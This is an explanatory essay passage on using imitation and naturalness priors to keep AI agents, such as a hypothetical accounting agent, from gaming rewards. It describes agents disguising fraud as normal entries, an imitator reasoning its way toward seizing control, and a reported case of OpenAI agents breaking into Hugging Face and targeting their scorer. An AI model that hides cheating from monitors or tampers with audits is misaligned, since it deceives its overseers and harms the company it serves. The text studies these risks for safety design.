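Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. Agent A produces an output $y$, and agent B rewards it with $B(y)$, an estimate of how good the output is. Maximizing this reward amounts to doing good work if $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate relative to A, which roughly means that A can't find errors in it to exploit. This is difficult even if B is smarter than A, partly because A may know things about its output that B does not. For example, the accounting agent has read the repair invoice, while the discriminator has only the entry. In an experiment, the simulated robot hand fooled its far more intelligent human judges because their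 view was limited.

Christiano proposed a scheme with a stronger judge in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A human and an AI imitator both attempt a task, and an AI evaluator guesses which of them produced each result. The evaluator gains a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess, and the imitator receives the opposite score. The human would almost never cause a catastrophe, so if the evaluator can recognise catastrophic consequences, it can treat them as evidence that the imitator produced the result. This gives the imitator a reason to avoid them.

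This protection depends on how well the evaluator can foresee consequences. The scheme also rewards the imitator only for passing as the human, not for doing the task well, so it lacks the incentive that leads to specification gaming in AMP.

Rewarding resemblance alone can favour failure over success, as Christiano illustrates in *Against mimicry*. A person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot can stack them only by taking 10 seconds, but it can knock them over just as a person does. Its best imitation of the person is to fail every time. Failing every time gives a KL divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's of $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats, whereas stacking slowly makes it infinite because the person never does that.

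In Christiano's solution, the human must complete the task but otherwise tries to pass as the imitator, in this case by stacking slowly. This works only if both can do the task in ways the evaluator can't tell apart. For example, if the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, both can cross a room, but the evaluator can tell which is which.

With AMP, the robot would instead learn to stack the blocks. Suppose success earns a task reward of 1 and the task and style rewards have equal weights. Stacking slowly then scores 0.5 in total, even with no style reward, while always failing scores about 0.05. But the robot would learn this only because AMP reintroduces a task reward, which a policy can game.

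A designer can also narrow the gap in ability by building the judge from the same network as the policy. Christiano notes that experiments with adversarial training show that the two need roughly equal ability, and the motion and music experiments suggest the same. The judge would also need access to whatever the policy knew when it acted, because equal ability doesn't give it equal information.

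### Harm that looks human

People lie, steal and seek power, so records of human behaviour include all three. If bookkeepers make one dishonest entry in 10,000, an agent that imitates them perfectly will get the highest possible style score while making about 1,000 dishonest entries in its first 10 million. If dishonesty also increases the task reward, the agent has a reason to be dishonest more often. Even an ideal discriminator that recognised every dishonest entry would only lower the style reward for each from 0.75 to 0.56 if the agent made them twice as often as people do.

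An AI may also face situations that lead people to behave badly. In a discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, one commenter worries that humans, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. For example, no bookkeeper has ever been in the position of an agent that runs as thousands of copies with access to every account in a company.

Cohen and Hutter's argument from history answers only the most extreme version of this objection, because people have often committed fraud, sabotage and persecution. Some people have also tried to gain as much power as they could, and they failed partly because others stopped them. An imitator with greater abilities might make the same attempt and succeed. Cohen and Hutter could reply that such an imitator would no longer resemble any person, but its training examples show what people did without those abilities. Both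 sides of this disagreement rely on argument rather than experimental evidence.

Filtering the reference data is an obvious remedy. The company could remove every entry its auditors have found to be fraudulent. A discriminator able to recognise the pattern would then give it almost no reward. DeepSeek similarly removed mixed-language reasoning from its training examples, which shows that filtering for a visible fault is practical on a large scale.

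Hidden faults are harder to remove because auditors can delete only the frauds they find, and the ones they miss will tend to be those that look most like honest work. Filtering also doesn't help when honest and dishonest entries have the same features. Even if the company removed every repair that a bookkeeper had falsely recorded as equipment, the real equipment purchases would remain, and the agent's false entries would look just like them.

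### Scoring consequences as well as manner

The false equipment entries look ordinary to the discriminator because it receives no information about the equipment itself. The company could add delivery notes, maintenance logs and stock records to the discriminator's input. An equipment purchase with no delivery is presumably rare in honest books, so it would then get a poor style score.

The insulin experiment supports this change, because penalizing unusual states helped the simulated patients and penalizing unusual doses did not. This was easier to achieve than it would be in a company, because the policy could not falsify the glucose readings and the harm appeared within the simulation. An accounting agent might write the delivery notes itself, and an inflated profit might not be discovered until years later.

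Scoring states also penalizes unusual success. A company that doubles its profit, whether honestly or by fraud, reaches a state that its history doesn't contain. A prior fitted only to that history gives no basis for preferring the honest company to the fraudulent one.

### Results that no human has produced

This problem grows when an AI is meant to do what people cannot. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians considered the hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture connected to the distribution of prime numbers, the most famous open problem in their field. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of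 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of Claude's written proof at 60,000 pages. Alpöge did not publish a version for human readers. A prior fitted to published mathematics would presumably have given the proof a terrible score, and a strict enough prior might have prevented Claude from producing it.

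However, much of the strangeness was unnecessary. Alpöge admitted he had made the proof long partly because he found big numbers funny, and he guessed that most of it wasn't needed. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, released a much shorter version. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this version has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original and proves the same theorems.

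A system could therefore search freely and make its result more human-like afterwards. This does not yet give people a proof they can follow without the code. Michael Rubinstein also wrote a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from AI models. Its second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long but still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

The proof's individual steps may also have been less strange than the proof as a whole. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, and that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A prior that scored short passages would have been less restrictive than one that scored whole proofs, and might have allowed such a proof, much as AMP let a character combine walking and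 punching. This is conjecture, because the work on the proof did not test any priors.

The experiments that measure how much human-likeness reduces performance all use simpler tasks. In one, a motion prior made a humanoid robot accelerate more slowly. For superhuman planning, the evidence is theoretical. Cohen and colleagues accept that any KL limit strict enough to rule out radically inhuman behaviour could reduce a superhuman system's performance. They describe their proposal as a way to get "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe.

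Christiano suggests improving the reference. A person works with the help of one AI, and a second AI learns to imitate the pair. The second AI can then help a person produce better examples for a third. Christiano is less certain how often this bootstrapping would work when it starts from what the human and the imitator can both do. Errors could also accumulate, because a fault that people miss in one round becomes part of the reference for the next.

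### Looking normal while pursuing other aims

A style score rewards an agent for looking normal, whatever its reasons. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should approximate the process that produces them. That process includes planning, and a system that plans may pursue aims other than the designer's.

Cohen and Hutter answer a related argument, which they trace to a 2008 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. It runs as follows:

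1. An imitator has to predict what a person would do, and very good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about.
2. The part of the imitator that makes these decisions has a goal, which is to predict accurately.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources.
4. That part of the imitator will recognise this and try to take control.

Their reply is that this part could explain everything it has experienced in training by assuming that its decisions affect only a computation that ends in a prediction. It could instead assume that its decisions also affect the outside world while the computation is running, for example through quirks of the hardware. This second model is much more complicated because it has to describe effects that have never occurred. A system that prefers simple explanations would not take the second model seriously,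 so it would have no reason to try to take control.

The reply is plausible for a pure imitator, but it doesn't apply to the accounting agent, whose entries move real money and whose reward depends on what happens next. That agent has to learn how its actions affect the world, even with a naturalness prior.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face have already tried to make cheating look legitimate. That incident was not a controlled experiment, and the check the agents expected was not a naturalness score. But an agent that gains from cheating and loses reward for looking unusual has the same incentive to disguise its cheating. The experiments with animated characters provide little evidence about this risk because a walking policy has no plans to conceal.

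A designer could reserve a second judge for inspection and never train the policy against it, so that training would not directly reward the policy for fooling that judge. The second judge would help only if it detected faults that the first missed, and in the study of human preferences for motion, simple measures tended to fail on the same examples as the learned critic. A policy that has learned to look normal in general may also pass a test it was never trained on.

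### Adding other safeguards to the prior

An agent could ask a person for help when it reaches an unfamiliar situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies this approach for mistakes that can't be undone, a possibility most learning theory excludes by assumption. The agent asks a mentor whenever its situation is unlike anything it has experienced. Like the pessimistic imitator, it has mathematical guarantees. Under standard assumptions, it performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help.

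For example, the accounting agent would ask before making its first payment in a foreign currency, but not before recording a repair as equipment, because it has recorded thousands of repairs and equipment purchases. The agent also needs a reason to ask. Cohen and colleagues point out that if stopping without choosing an action scores zero, the optimizer will choose one itself whenever its KL limit allows. The mentor also may not know the answer when a task is beyond human ability.

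Another option is to restrict some actions and leave others free. The company could require the agent to handle payments and changes to suppliers' bank details as its bookkeepers did, but let it forecast sales and look for savings by any method. This would preserve much of the benefit of superhuman analysis. The approach has a precedent in robotics, where designers used a motion prior for walking and climbing stairs but not for running or jumping.

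Somebody has to decide which actions to restrict. Laidlaw and colleagues object in *Correlated Proxies* that adding constraints only moves the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. That objection is weaker here, because the ways money can leave a company are much easier to list than all possible frauds. But unrestricted actions can still affect restricted ones. A misleading forecast could persuade a manager to approve a payment that the agent could not have made alone.

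A solution may not need to resemble human work if its outcome can be checked directly. The Lean and Mathlib communities could verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis whether or not it looked human. They used two independent tools to compare its statement with an established version that experts had vetted, and they ran the proof through several separately written checkers. They ran these checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. Together, the checks addressed most of the ways someone could have gamed the verification.

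Honest accounting has no equally complete test, but auditors can ask the bank for its records, contact suppliers and count the equipment. They would find only a repaired machine, not the one the agent claimed to have bought. Because such checks are expensive, auditors usually examine a sample. If they check a random 5% of entries, they have a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20 false entries, but only a 5% chance of catching a false entry if there is just one.

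The prior and the audit discourage different kinds of gaming. The prior makes thousands of strange payments unprofitable, and the audit makes it risky to repeat an ordinary-looking fraud. If auditors also check every large entry, a single false entry must be small to escape detection. This assumes that the agent can't interfere with the audit, but many of the OpenAI agents focused on reaching the scorer.
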